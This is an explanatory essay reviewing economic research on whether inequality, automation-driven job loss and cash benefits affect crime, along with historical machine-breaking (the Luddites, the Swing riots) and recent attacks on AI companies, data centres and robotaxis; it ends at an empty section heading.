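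Living near richer people is sometimes associated with less violence. Ejlskov, Antonsen and colleagues, in *Multilevel interactions between family and neighbourhood socioeconomic indices in childhood and later* (2023), followed over a million people born in Denmark. Men from low-income families had 88 fewer convictions for violence per 10,000 a year if they lived in affluent rather than deprived neighbourhoods. For women the difference was 25. Poor families living in rich areas may be unusual in other ways, but if resentment of rich neighbours were a strong cause of violence, those in affluent neighbourhoods should have had more convictions.

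Richer areas may still attract thieves from outside. LSE's *How neighborhood inequality leads to higher crime rates* reports that Neil Metz and Mariya Burdina found more property crime in richer blocks of three US cities when the income gap between those blocks and their poorest neighbouring area was wider. Both this and the Danish finding can be right, because the Danish study counted offenders by where they lived, while Metz and Burdina counted crimes by where they happened.

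For murder, local poverty seems to matter more than local inequality. *Absolute versus relative socioeconomic disadvantage and homicide* compared US ZIP codes and found that homicide was associated with low local income, not local inequality, although inequality across the state also mattered. McCool and Codding (2023), in *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed*, found that poverty and inequality together best explained differences in homicide rates between states.

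By far the largest estimate comes from Mexico's drug war. *Income Inequality and Violent Crime*, which covers more than 2,000 municipalities, found that a one-point rise in the Gini index between 2006 and 2010 led to over 10 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people. Schargrodsky and Freira's worldwide estimate is less than one more homicide per 100,000 for the same rise. The Mexican effect was smaller between 1990 and 2005, before the drug war. Trafficking may explain the difference, since Dell and colleagues found that job losses from factory closures raised killings only where traffickers were operating.

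Crime can also change who lives where, because people who can afford to leave a dangerous district often do. Torrats-Espinosa and Sharkey (2025), in *The Fall of Violence and the Reconfiguration of Urban Neighborhoods*, found that falling crime changed how segregated rich and poor were in 500 US cities. Researchers who compare neighbourhoods at a single date can mistake the results of such moves for an effect of inequality on crime. Hipp (2025) examines this problem in *Accounting for Feedback Effects in Neighbourhoods and Crime Research*.

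Having less money may explain little of the difference in crime between rich and poor. Swedish men in the poorest tenth are five times as likely to be convicted over five years as men in the richest tenth. But *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023) studied about 280,000 lottery players and found that winning a million kronor (around $150,000) did not make them less likely to offend. The margin of error rules out a reduction even one-fifth as large as the difference between income groups would suggest. Most players were not destitute, so the study is a poor test of how a windfall would affect someone about to be evicted.

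### Wider pay gaps without mass unemployment

Automation can widen the gap between rich and poor while nearly everyone still has a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, treat production as a set of tasks divided among machines and groups of workers. When machines take over some of a group's tasks, its members compete for the rest, which pushes down their pay. Some move into other groups' work and lower pay there too.

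They estimate that the falling relative pay of workers who did routine tasks in rapidly automating industries accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure over about four decades. Their measure also captures some work that moved abroad. In their 2021 working paper, they report that weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms played no major role. Automation can change pay a lot while raising productivity only a little, and Robohub gives self-checkout machines as an example. A machine that barely cuts costs can still replace a cashier, but it won't raise national income enough to create much new work.

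The last row of the table shows the same thing on a small scale. All ten households still have work and the town's total income is unchanged at $480,000, but the Gini has risen from 0.30 to 0.35.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate covers gaps in pay between groups of workers, such as those with and without a degree. It leaves out profits and inherited wealth, the sources of cyberpunk's great fortunes, so it is better evidence for how Gibson depicts the poor than for how he depicts the rich.

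No study appears to have traced the whole path from automation through inequality to crime. Mocan and Unel came closest by linking technology to lower pay for unskilled workers, and lower pay to more theft. But falling pay makes workers poorer as well as widening the gap between them and others, so this result does not separate the effect of inequality from that of poverty. Liang and colleagues linked robots to arrests but did not test whether inequality explained the link.

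A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. The Gini for US household income rose by a fifth between 1980 and 2016, from about 40 points to 48. At an elasticity of 0.5, that implies about 10 percent more violent crime. If automation caused 50 to 70 percent of the rise in inequality, it added 5 to 7 percent to violent crime. That share is generous because the estimate behind it covers only wages. Recorded violent crime fell by about a third over those years, so other causes were much stronger.

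### Do guards move crime to poorer areas?

Guards can protect a building partly by moving crime to its neighbours. In *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2021) used a decade of records on every bank robbery in Italy. Hiring a guard cut a bank's risk of robbery by 35 to 40 percent, but more than half of the robberies averted there moved to nearby banks without guards. Guards still reduced total robberies, and the nearby banks need not be in poorer areas.

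Private police who patrol whole districts may do more. *The Effect of Private Police on Crime* compared city blocks on either side of the boundary where a private university's extra patrols stopped, and estimated that the patrols cut crime by 43 to 73 percent. This comparison alone can't show whether the patrols prevented crime or moved it. If ten burglaries move from the patrolled side to the other, the difference between the two sides grows by twenty while the total stays the same. *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement* (Heaton, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) found no immediate change in crime when a university police force expanded its territory, though crime there was much lower in the long run.

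Ordinary guards may be less useful over a large area. *Private Security and Deterrence* found that private police deterred crime on American college campuses about as well as public police, but found no evidence that security guards deterred it. The Italian guards each watched a single bank, whereas a guard at the gate of a housing estate can't see most of the houses.

Guarded enclaves could divide a city even if they prevented some crime. In a theoretical model by Galiani (2016), concentrating the police in some neighbourhoods separates rich from poor, while spreading them evenly allows the two to mix. But the rich can undo that mixing by paying for their own security and closing themselves off. The model also implies that concentrated policing brings the greatest total benefit, so a government would have to choose between a safer city overall and a fairer one.

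Latin America has many private guards and great inequality, but the rich there are less safe than the rich in the fiction. Schargrodsky and Freira found that affluent people suffered more robberies than the poor, while the poor suffered more homicides. Guards may protect a home better than they protect someone driving to work. The figures also already reflect the protection the rich have paid for, so the effect of inequality on crime might be larger without it.

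A city can become safer and more unequal at the same time. The sociologist Noli Brazil and others make this point about Chicago in *The Safety Gap*, a study of neighbourhood homicide from 1992 to 2025. For example, if yearly killings fell from 10 to 2 in a rich district and from 60 to 40 in a poor one of the same size, both would be safer, but the poor district would go from six times as deadly as the rich one to twenty times as deadly.

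## Does crime still rise when people without work have an income?

The citizens of Mega-City One have food, homes and welfare payments but no work, and crime is constant. If that is realistic, replacing the wages people lose to automation will not prevent crime. Losing a job takes away both money and something to do all day, so a study of layoffs alone can't show which loss has more effect on crime. Changes to benefit rules and compulsory courses for the unemployed provide better evidence, because they can change either people's income or how they spend their days without much affecting the other.

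### Brazil's 16-month rule

In Brazil, people who lose a formal job through no fault of their own can draw unemployment insurance for three to five months if they have worked for at least the previous six months. Those who have claimed before can claim again only if at least 16 months separate the two layoffs. For example, a worker who claimed after losing a job on 1 January 2010 could claim again after a layoff in May 2011 but not after one in mid-April. Workers laid off just before and just after the 16-month cutoff are otherwise much alike, so comparing them, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, comes close to an experiment.

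Britto and colleagues studied 270,880 workers who lost their jobs within 60 days of the cutoff for benefits. Those who just qualified were 57 percentage points more likely to draw benefits, which replaced 78 percent of their former pay on average. Among those who just missed out, 0.37 percent were prosecuted for a crime in the first six months. The rate was 21 percent lower among those who qualified, or about 8 fewer people per 10,000. Some who qualified never claimed, so the reduction among people who received the money was probably larger, at about 37 percent, which is enough to cancel the whole increase in crime after a layoff.

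These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. If benefits had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 12. Most of the reduction was among workers under 30, whose prosecution rate was 30 percent lower if they qualified for benefits. For older workers the difference was 7.5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

People with benefits had more free time than those without, since they worked 39 percent fewer months in the first half-year. They also had no extra reason to fear arrest, because Brazil doesn't cancel unemployment benefits when the police arrest someone. The benefits most likely reduced crime by helping people pay their bills.

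If so, the protection should have ended when the payments stopped, and it did. Britto and colleagues followed 3.2 million people who had used up the full five months of benefits, and counted arrests of people caught in the act. When the payments stopped, the recipients' arrest rate jumped by 36 percent relative to that of similar workers who had kept their jobs, and by 55 percent among younger recipients. They had known for months when the last payment would come, but many had evidently not saved enough.

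Even so, the benefits seem to have prevented crimes and not just postponed them. Three years after the layoff, workers under 30 who had qualified were still 10 to 15 percent less likely to have been prosecuted since losing their jobs than those who had not. The estimate is imprecise, but there is no sign that this gap closed after the benefits ended.

### Why did benefits matter less in Denmark?

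Bennett and Ouazad separated the effect of unemployment benefits from that of lost earnings by using changes in the Danish formula that links benefits to previous earnings. They concluded that benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings on crime.

The Danish and Brazilian findings may conflict less than they seem to. Britto and colleagues compared having a benefit with having none, whereas the changes to the Danish formula raised or lowered benefits somewhat. A little more money each month is unlikely to change what people do if the smaller amount already covers the rent. Danes can also apply for social assistance, which has no time limit. Brazil's only other national support is Bolsa Família, a programme for extremely poor families that pays an average of 16 percent of the minimum wage.

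The Danish men were also all 30 or older, and benefits had no clear effect on crime among Brazilians of that age either. Crime did spike in Denmark when men's eligibility ended, so some of them probably needed the money.

The size of the benefit can matter more to people with fewer other resources. In *The Effects of Job Loss on Crime*, Rose (2018) used a bend in an American benefit formula to study former offenders, and concluded that economic incentives were an important reason they reoffended after losing a job. According to Britto and colleagues' summary, a 10 percent increase in benefits reduced reoffending by 5.4 percent over the next nine months.

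### Young people who lost disability payments

Supplemental Security Income is a US programme that pays cash to poor people with disabilities. Under a 1996 welfare law, children on the programme who turned 18 after 22 August 1996 had to have a fresh review at that age, while nearly everyone slightly older moved on to adult payments without one. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, compared what happened to the two groups over the next two decades.

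Losing the payments, worth nearly $10,000 a year, raised criminal charges by about 20 percent, from 2.04 to 2.50 per person. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud, drug dealing and prostitution, rose by 60 percent, and other charges by only 10 percent. The chance of being incarcerated in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 percent. Some of the young people found jobs instead, but losing the payments was twice as likely to lead to a charge for an offence that brings in money as to steady work at around the minimum wage.

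The effect on crime outlasted most of the difference in income. The gap between the groups in the share receiving payments shrank from 45 percentage points in 1997–2001 to 14 in 2007–2012, because many people in the older group eventually lost theirs too. Yet over the same periods, the gap in the chance of being charged with a money-making crime grew from 3.6 points to 5.7. A criminal record can keep people out of honest work for years. The recession also seems to have led some people to offend for the first time, since about a third of the later effect came from people who had worked before and had never been charged.

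Taxpayers gained little from the cuts. For each person who lost the payments, the government saved about $49,000 over two decades, counting benefits, healthcare and extra tax revenue. It spent about $41,000 of that on additional policing, courts and prisons, and the crimes cost their victims about $85,600.

A laid-off machinist may react differently from these young people, who had disabilities. The review was especially likely to remove those with mental or behavioural conditions. Many also lost Medicaid, the public health insurance that usually comes with the payments, so untreated illness may explain some of the crime. In South Carolina, young people with mental health disorders commit more violent crime after losing Medicaid on their nineteenth birthday, according to Knowable Magazine's *Property crime and violent crime have different solutions*, an interview with the economists Jens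 Ludwig and Kevin Schnepel.

### A benefit cut for refugees

Denmark cut benefits by about 40 percent for refugees who received residency after 1 July 2002. Parliament passed the law only about a month beforehand, and asylum applications took 15 months on average, so refugees could not realistically choose which group they joined. Dustmann, Landersø and Andersen compared refugees who received residency just before that date with those who received it just after in *Refugee Benefit Cuts* (2024). The table shows the percentage of parents convicted of a crime committed in their first year or first five years as residents.

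| Crime | First year, old benefits | First year, reduced benefits | Five years, old benefits | Five years, reduced benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 1.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Property crime | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Theft from supermarkets | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Violence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The cut more than doubled the first-year crime rate, almost entirely because of shoplifting from supermarkets. Convictions among women nearly tripled. Violence did not clearly change, but violent convictions were so rare that even a doubling could have gone unnoticed.

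Idleness is a poor explanation for these thefts. To keep their benefits, refugees in both groups had to spend about 30 hours a week in language lessons and job training, and at first the lower benefits pushed more of them into jobs. Some women stopped working or attending classes because the new rules left them with little or no benefit of their own to lose, so they may have had more free time. But stealing groceries suggests need more than boredom. When a new government restored the old rates in 2012, women's convictions fell again.

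Teenagers reacted differently from adults. Dustmann, Andersen and Landersø (2024) report in a later summary, *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts for Refugees*, that among those aged 14 to 18 when they received residency, the share convicted within five years rose from 16 to 28 percent. Their offending increased only later, and it included violent crime as well as theft. Losing money can therefore eventually lead to violence, even if the adults in the household only steal.

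People whose own benefits never changed may also have committed more crime. *Welfare Programs and Crime Spillovers* (Jinkins, Kuka and Labanca, 2025) studied people who lived in the same buildings as these refugees. Having a neighbour on the reduced benefits raised a non-Danish resident's chance of a conviction over ten years by 8.9 percentage points, or 57 percent. There was no clear change among Danish residents, or among all neighbours combined.

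Jinkins and colleagues suggest that people who see others steal and get away with it come to think the risk is low. The effect was stronger where fewer reported crimes ended in a conviction, and where the refugee and the neighbour came from the same country or spoke related languages. Extra policing is unlikely to explain the effect, because the neighbours also had more convictions for crimes in other municipalities.

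The size of this effect is hard to believe. In buildings with one refugee family, the cut led to property convictions for about 5 in every 100 refugees, but to convictions of some kind for 9 in every 100 non-Danish neighbours. Even if everyone who lived near a newly convicted refugee had followed their example, that would barely account for the neighbours' convictions. Either many refugees stole without getting caught, or the estimate is too high. The estimate matters for the cost of the policy, because IZA World of Labor's *Beyond the target* calculates that each dollar spent on restoring the benefits would bring 98 cents of social value if only the refugees' own crimes counted, and $1.18 if the neighbours' crimes were included.

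### A guaranteed income in Manitoba

Unlike these benefits, which only some people could get, a Canadian experiment called Mincome guaranteed a minimum income to every resident of the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, from late 1974 to the end of 1977. A family of four with no earnings could receive the equivalent of 19,500 Canadian dollars a year at 2014 prices, about half of the median household income. The payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, reaching zero at earnings of $39,000. Recipients did not have to work or look for work.

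*The Impact of an Experimental Guaranteed Income on Crime and Violence* (Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons, 2020) compared crime in Dauphin, where the experiment took place, with crime in similar towns in Manitoba and Saskatchewan from 1972 to 1980. Relative to those towns, Dauphin had 1,400 fewer crimes per 100,000 people a year during the experiment, against an average of about 8,000. It had 350 fewer violent crimes per 100,000 people a year, against an average of about 600. Property crime also fell significantly.

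Violence in Dauphin fell by a larger proportion than theft, which is not what we would expect if people with a secure income turned to crime out of boredom. Assaults made up about nine-tenths of the town's violent crime in the two years with detailed figures, and Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons suspect that many took place between partners. Couples with a guaranteed income may have argued less about money, and women could better afford to leave violent men. The police figures don't identify partner violence, so this remains a guess.

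But Dauphin was one town with fewer than 9,000 people, so the fall in violence amounts to about 31 crimes a year. A few violent men moving away, or police officers handling family disputes differently, could explain much of that. At least 18 percent of people in the town and its surrounding district received payments at some point, but most probably never did. To cause the fall, the money would have had to greatly change recipients' behaviour or affect other people too. In Seattle and Denver, where similar experiments gave money to scattered families, an early analysis found little effect on crime.

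Research on Cherokee children in North Carolina, which Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons cite, gives some support to Dauphin's result. The children's tribe opened a casino and began paying every member a share of the profits. Children in households that received the money had a 22 percent lower risk of minor offences.

### Alaska's annual dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, whatever their income, a yearly dividend from its oil investment fund. In *Universal Cash and Crime*, Watson, Guettabi and Reimer (2020) analysed daily police reports from 2000 to 2016 in Anchorage, the state's largest city. Recipients get the money at about the same time, usually in early October, so the payment probably caused any abrupt change in crime just afterwards.

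Watson and colleagues report in their published summary that incidents involving alcohol or drugs rose by 14 percent on the day after the payment and by 10 percent over the next four weeks, while property crime fell by 8 percent. Violence did not change on average. The figures are larger in a manuscript of the article, with 17 percent more substance abuse and 12 percent less property crime. There they also report that violence rose in years with bigger dividends, but property crime fell by no more than usual.

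The changes over a full year were small, which is unsurprising because the dividend usually makes up less than a tenth of a family's income. At its highest in the years studied, in 2008, it was $3,269 per person. A dividend of this size can't show how people would behave if it replaced their wages. It does show that people can spend a large sum on heavy drinking as well as rent when it arrives all at once, which is a reason to prefer smaller, regular payments.

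Schnepel told Knowable Magazine that cash and benefits generally reduce theft and burglary but have little or no effect on violence. Dauphin and the refugee teenagers may be exceptions. Money also seems to affect crime mainly among people who would otherwise run short. That would explain why a 40 percent benefit cut more than doubled convictions among Danish refugees, while large lottery wins made no difference to crime among mostly comfortable Swedes.

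### Does it help to keep people busy?

In 1993, Denmark passed a law requiring unemployed people to take part in training or other activities for part of the time they drew benefits. Bennett and Ouazad found less crime during these active periods than during passive ones, when people received money without having to take part. Men received benefits in both periods, so money alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the passive period came first, and people who are still unemployed later may differ from those who have already found work.

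Random assignment avoids that problem. In 2005 and 2006, the Danish labour market authority assigned a randomly chosen group of unemployed people in two counties, all with unemployment insurance, to an intensive activation programme. Andersen used the trial in *Unemployment and crime* to study offending as well as employment. The trial can't fully separate the effect of being occupied from the effect of money, because some people may find a paid job sooner through the programme, or take one to get out of it. Fallesen and colleagues found that the fall in crime under the Danish programme for uninsured men was mainly in property crime.

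Summer job programmes for American teenagers have had their most striking effect on violence. Many cities have more applicants than places, so they choose by lottery. According to Schnepel, studies in Chicago and Boston found that winning a job can reduce a teenager's chance of committing a violent crime by up to 50 percent, though this is the largest effect and covers only one summer. The wages don't seem to be the main reason, because violence did not fall most among the teenagers who gained most financially. Programmes for adults have had little effect on violence.

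What people do with their time may matter more than being busy. At Chicago's juvenile detention centre, young people used to spend their afternoons watching television. Ludwig led an experiment there in which a course on decision-making reduced violent reoffending by 21 percent. He points out that most assaults start with an argument, and that someone who has learned to walk away can stop the argument from getting worse. A summer job may teach a little of the same self-control, along with punctuality, but sky surfing in Mega-City One probably would not.

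### Temporary benefits and permanent job loss

Unemployment insurance suits people who will find another job before it runs out. Brazil pays it for up to five months, and most US states have similar limits. But Brazilian men's formal earnings had not recovered four years after a mass layoff. If machines eliminate a worker's whole trade, the payments could end long before the worker has learned another, and crime might then rise as it did when Brazilians used up their benefits.

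The usual objection to longer benefits is that recipients take longer to find work, and in Brazil those who qualified stayed unemployed 25 percent longer. This matters less if automation has left few jobs to find. Britto and colleagues recommend combining income support with help to return to work. That help makes sense for someone whose skills another employer still needs, but in a city where robots do nearly everything, it would mostly prepare people for jobs that don't exist.

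Insurance also misses many of the people most likely to offend. Brazilians who have spent less than six months in a job get nothing, and neither do teenagers who have never had one. Yet young adults accounted for more than their share of the extra arrests in American counties with more robots. Payments based on need could reach them. Britto and colleagues report that crime around Brazilian schools fell by 6.5 percent after the government extended Bolsa Família to 16- and 17-year-olds. During the Great Depression, millions of Americans had no job to go back to, and Britto and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10 percent increase in relief spending in that period reduced crime by 1.5 percent. Much of that relief was paid public work, which gave people something to do as well as money.

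If Mega-City One really fed and housed everyone, it should have less theft than a city that left its unemployed with nothing. It could still have many fights, since money reduces violence less reliably than it reduces theft. The best evidence that work reduces violence comes from teenagers in summer jobs. Nobody has tested what happens when most adults have a secure income and no prospect of work for the rest of their lives. Dauphin's experiment lasted three years, and its residents knew it would end.

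## Do displaced workers riot or attack machines?

Rioting and stealing need different explanations, though fiction often treats them as one breakdown of order. A thief keeps the proceeds, but someone who smashes a machine has nothing to sell afterwards. If the attack forces employers to raise wages, workers who stayed at home benefit just as much, while only the machine-breaker risks prison or the gallows. In Becker's model hardly anyone would take that risk, so attacks on machines usually depend on a shared demand and on neighbours who won't talk to the police. Theft and rioting therefore need not rise together in a town. The revolt in *Player Piano* and the "bot-bashing" that Europol imagines for 2035 are protests more than crime waves.

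### What did the Luddites want?

The Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers, many of them still employed, who attacked machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Knitters had used the stocking frames they broke in Nottinghamshire for about two centuries, but the Luddites objected to how employers were using them. Binfield (2004) explains in *Writings of the Luddites* that employers were using wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into shoddy stockings. They also hired "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

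In February 1811 the knitters first removed the jack-wires, without which the frames would not work, and left them in local churches, according to the historian Carl Griffin in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. They would return the wires if employers paid fair prices, hired apprenticed men and stopped paying in goods instead of cash. When the employers refused, knitters smashed about 60 frames in the village of Arnold in one night. That November a group attacked a house at Bulwell. The defenders shot one of the attackers dead, but the group broke in and destroyed every wide frame, leaving the standard ones alone. As the dispute continued, the knitters also broke some standard frames on which employers paid low wages or employed women.

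| Region | Main targets | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and nearby counties | Wide stocking frames | Low pay, untrained workers and shoddy goods |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | Shearing frames | The machines did the work of croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Steam-powered looms | Weavers' pay was falling while food prices rose |

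The Yorkshire croppers are the clearest case of technological unemployment. A letter to one mill owner, reprinted in *Riotous Assemblies* (Randall 2006), gave him until the end of the following week to take down his "detestable Shearing Frames" before 300 men came to destroy them. After two Luddites died in a failed attack on Rawfolds mill in April 1812, the croppers decided to kill the owners of the large mills, and murdered one of them, William Horsfall.

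Binfield doubts that machines were the main threat even then. War had closed foreign markets to British cloth, and food was scarce and expensive. Machines were the easiest target to reach. The attacks died down after the government lifted its trade restrictions, food prices fell and some employers made concessions, though soldiers and spies also helped to end them.

Parliament responded with *The Frame Breaking Act*, passed on 20 March 1812, which made it punishable by death to break a stocking or lace frame, or to force a way into a building intending to break one. The previous maximum was 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Anyone who had someone else's frame at home and failed to report an attack on it could also go to prison. Hansard's record of the 20 February debate includes one speaker's objection that the bill might take lives without preventing any attacks, since witnesses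 had been hard to find even when the penalty was transportation.

Griffin calls the Act ineffectual because frame-breaking continued into March, but the Act passed only on the 20th of that month, so this is weak evidence. The Yorkshire attacks that spring don't show that it failed either, because it covered machinery for making stockings and lace and did not obviously apply to shearing frames. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the 17 men hanged at York in January 1813 included George Mellor, one of Horsfall's killers. The Act was due to expire in March 1814, and a second Frame Breaking Act replaced the death penalty with transportation for at least seven years.

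### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing machines are a clearer example of technological unemployment than stocking frames. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income separating grain from its husks by hand. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men broke a threshing machine at Wingmore in Kent. By 1832 there had been about 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including machine-breaking, arson, looting and attacks on officials. People called them the Swing riots because many threatening letters were signed "Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) estimates how much the machines contributed to the unrest.

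Nobody counted the machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers, and added machines mentioned in official surveys of farming. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in the rest. Machines also seem to have put people out of work, but only in winter. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment at 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. Since the average in their data is 12.8 percent, these figures are probably the rise in unemployment from summer to winter.

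The count of machines from advertisements misses most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. Farmers may also have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Both problems would make the machines' role in the riots look smaller than it was.

Caprettini and Voth used soil type to avoid this problem. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Soil therefore affected where farmers used the machines, and the threat of a riot could not change the soil. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish had similar population densities, poor relief and numbers of earlier riots, so machines are the most likely reason for the difference in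 riots in 1830.

The share of the riots that the machines caused is much less certain. In the simple comparison, each recorded machine was associated with almost 0.4 extra riots, which would mean machines caused only about 8 percent of all the riots. The soil method gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so this higher figure implies that machines caused about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the average of 0.31 that took place. The first estimate is almost certainly too low and the second looks too high, though the second's margin of error includes the possibility that machines caused about two-thirds of the riots.

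The link was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger in parishes whose landowners had enclosed the commons, where labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons use the simple method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

Machines alone did not cause the riots, since in many places they had been running for decades before anyone attacked them. Voth said in an interview with the American Economic Association that someone will always set off unrest, so the question is what conditions let it spread. The summer of 1830 was wet, the harvest was poor, and news had arrived of a revolution in France. Then a court sentenced the first Kent machine-breakers to four days in jail, when it could have transported them for seven years. Griffin argues that workers elsewhere took the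 light sentence as a sign that the men had been right, and the attacks spread.

Some of the people behind the attacks had lost no work. Small farmers joined the gang in Kent. During an earlier outbreak in 1822, a Norfolk farmer bribed men to break a threshing machine, probably because large farms that could afford the machines were undercutting small ones.

### Lawsuits, votes and strikes

Workers now have other ways to fight back, including lawsuits. In *Do robots sharpen labour lawsuits in developing countries?*, Tang, Xiao and Luo (2024) studied 286 Chinese cities from 2007 to 2019. A one-unit increase in robot exposure, apparently one more robot per 1,000 workers, was associated with 4.4 percent more labour lawsuits. Claims over pay and social insurance rose by similar amounts. When they used American robot adoption to isolate the effect of technology, the increase was 14.7 percent, though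 that estimate is much less precise.

The effect was smaller in provinces with more lawyers or more union members. Tang and colleagues think breaking contracts costs employers more there, so workers have less reason to sue. One weakness is that the lawsuits come from a website of published judgments, and Chinese courts only began publishing systematically in 2014. If courts in industrial cities published more of their cases, those cities would seem to have more disputes. A lawsuit may recover unpaid wages, but it doesn't remove the robot or bring back the job. The study also doesn't show whether people who sued would otherwise have protested in the street.

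Robots also seem to affect elections. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that in 2016, Donald Trump had more support in parts of the United States that were more exposed to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

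Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in western Europe. Because automation may already have affected a person's current job, they estimated what job someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before. People whose likely jobs were more vulnerable to robots gave more support to the radical right and, to a lesser extent, the radical left. Radical-right parties campaign mainly against immigration, so anger about automation may end up directed at foreigners.

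These voters need not have lost their jobs. The political scientist Thomas Kurer found that a sense of falling behind other groups, rather than poverty itself, drew people to right-wing populist parties. This is closer to Merton's idea of strain than to financial hardship.

There is far less research on whether robots lead to street protests, but workers do strike over automation. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days over pay and automation. Early the next year, their union reached a contract that limits how ports can introduce new machines, much the same kind of agreement the knitters of 1811 had wanted.

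### Who attacks driverless cars and AI companies?

The man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in April 2026 seems to have feared human extinction, not unemployment. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), prosecutors say the 20-year-old travelled from Texas to San Francisco, threw a petrol bomb that started a small fire on Altman's gate, and then hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. A document cited in the criminal complaint discussed "our impending extinction". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. Those details make it harder to treat the attack as a sign of wider opinion.

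Other attacks have involved data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* reports that someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, lists water pollution, higher electricity bills and constant noise among the reasons why residents oppose these buildings. It also mentions a lack of jobs, meaning that data centres employ few people, not that they have replaced workers. The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reports that an Arizona grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man in November 2026 over a bomb at an electricity substation that serves a data centre. The data centre's being nearby doesn't prove that it was the reason for the bombing.

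Ideology explains some of the violence. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025, one of a series of attacks in Europe and North America. Two self-described "ecofascists" complained of "AI slop", but they attacked Muslims at a San Diego mosque. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* counts that shooting among those inspired by the 2019 mosque massacre in Christchurch, New Zealand.

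People who damage cameras often object to surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *They’re firebombing CEOs and shooting at local officials* cites The Guardian's count of at least 33 apparent protests of this kind against one company's licence-plate cameras, in 23 states. The article also reports that a congressional candidate in Tennessee admitted shooting four licence-plate readers in July 2026, for reasons still unclear.

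The reasons for attacks on driverless cars are often unknown. Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, had several cases in 2026:

- In San Francisco, vandals attacked a car with a passenger inside, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. The city's mayor had also complained that the cars made holiday traffic jams worse, which gives some residents a grievance unrelated to work.
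- In Los Angeles, police arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on a car. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) describes the rampage but offers no motive.
- In Denver, police suspect one man of egging the company's cars about 30 times since September. They aren't sure they can charge him with a crime, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

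In 2018 an Arizona man who pointed a gun at a Waymo vehicle told police that he hated the cars and mentioned that an Uber test car had killed someone. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Delivery robots mostly make the news when passers-by kick them, tip them over or take the food. The culprits are seldom identified, and even more rarely asked about their employment.

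No one in these cases is known to have acted because a machine took their job. Job loss may still motivate other attacks, since a laid-off driver who scratches a robotaxi at night leaves no statement of motive. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage examines AI as a source of grievance in CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's counterterrorism journal. According to the summary in Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI is already changing the economic and social conditions from which political violence can emerge. The warning is plausible, and the extremists in *Burn-In* follow the same logic, but recent attacks give little evidence that displaced workers are the ones turning violent. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano warns against treating legitimate worries about technology as a security threat.

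### What turns a grievance into violence?

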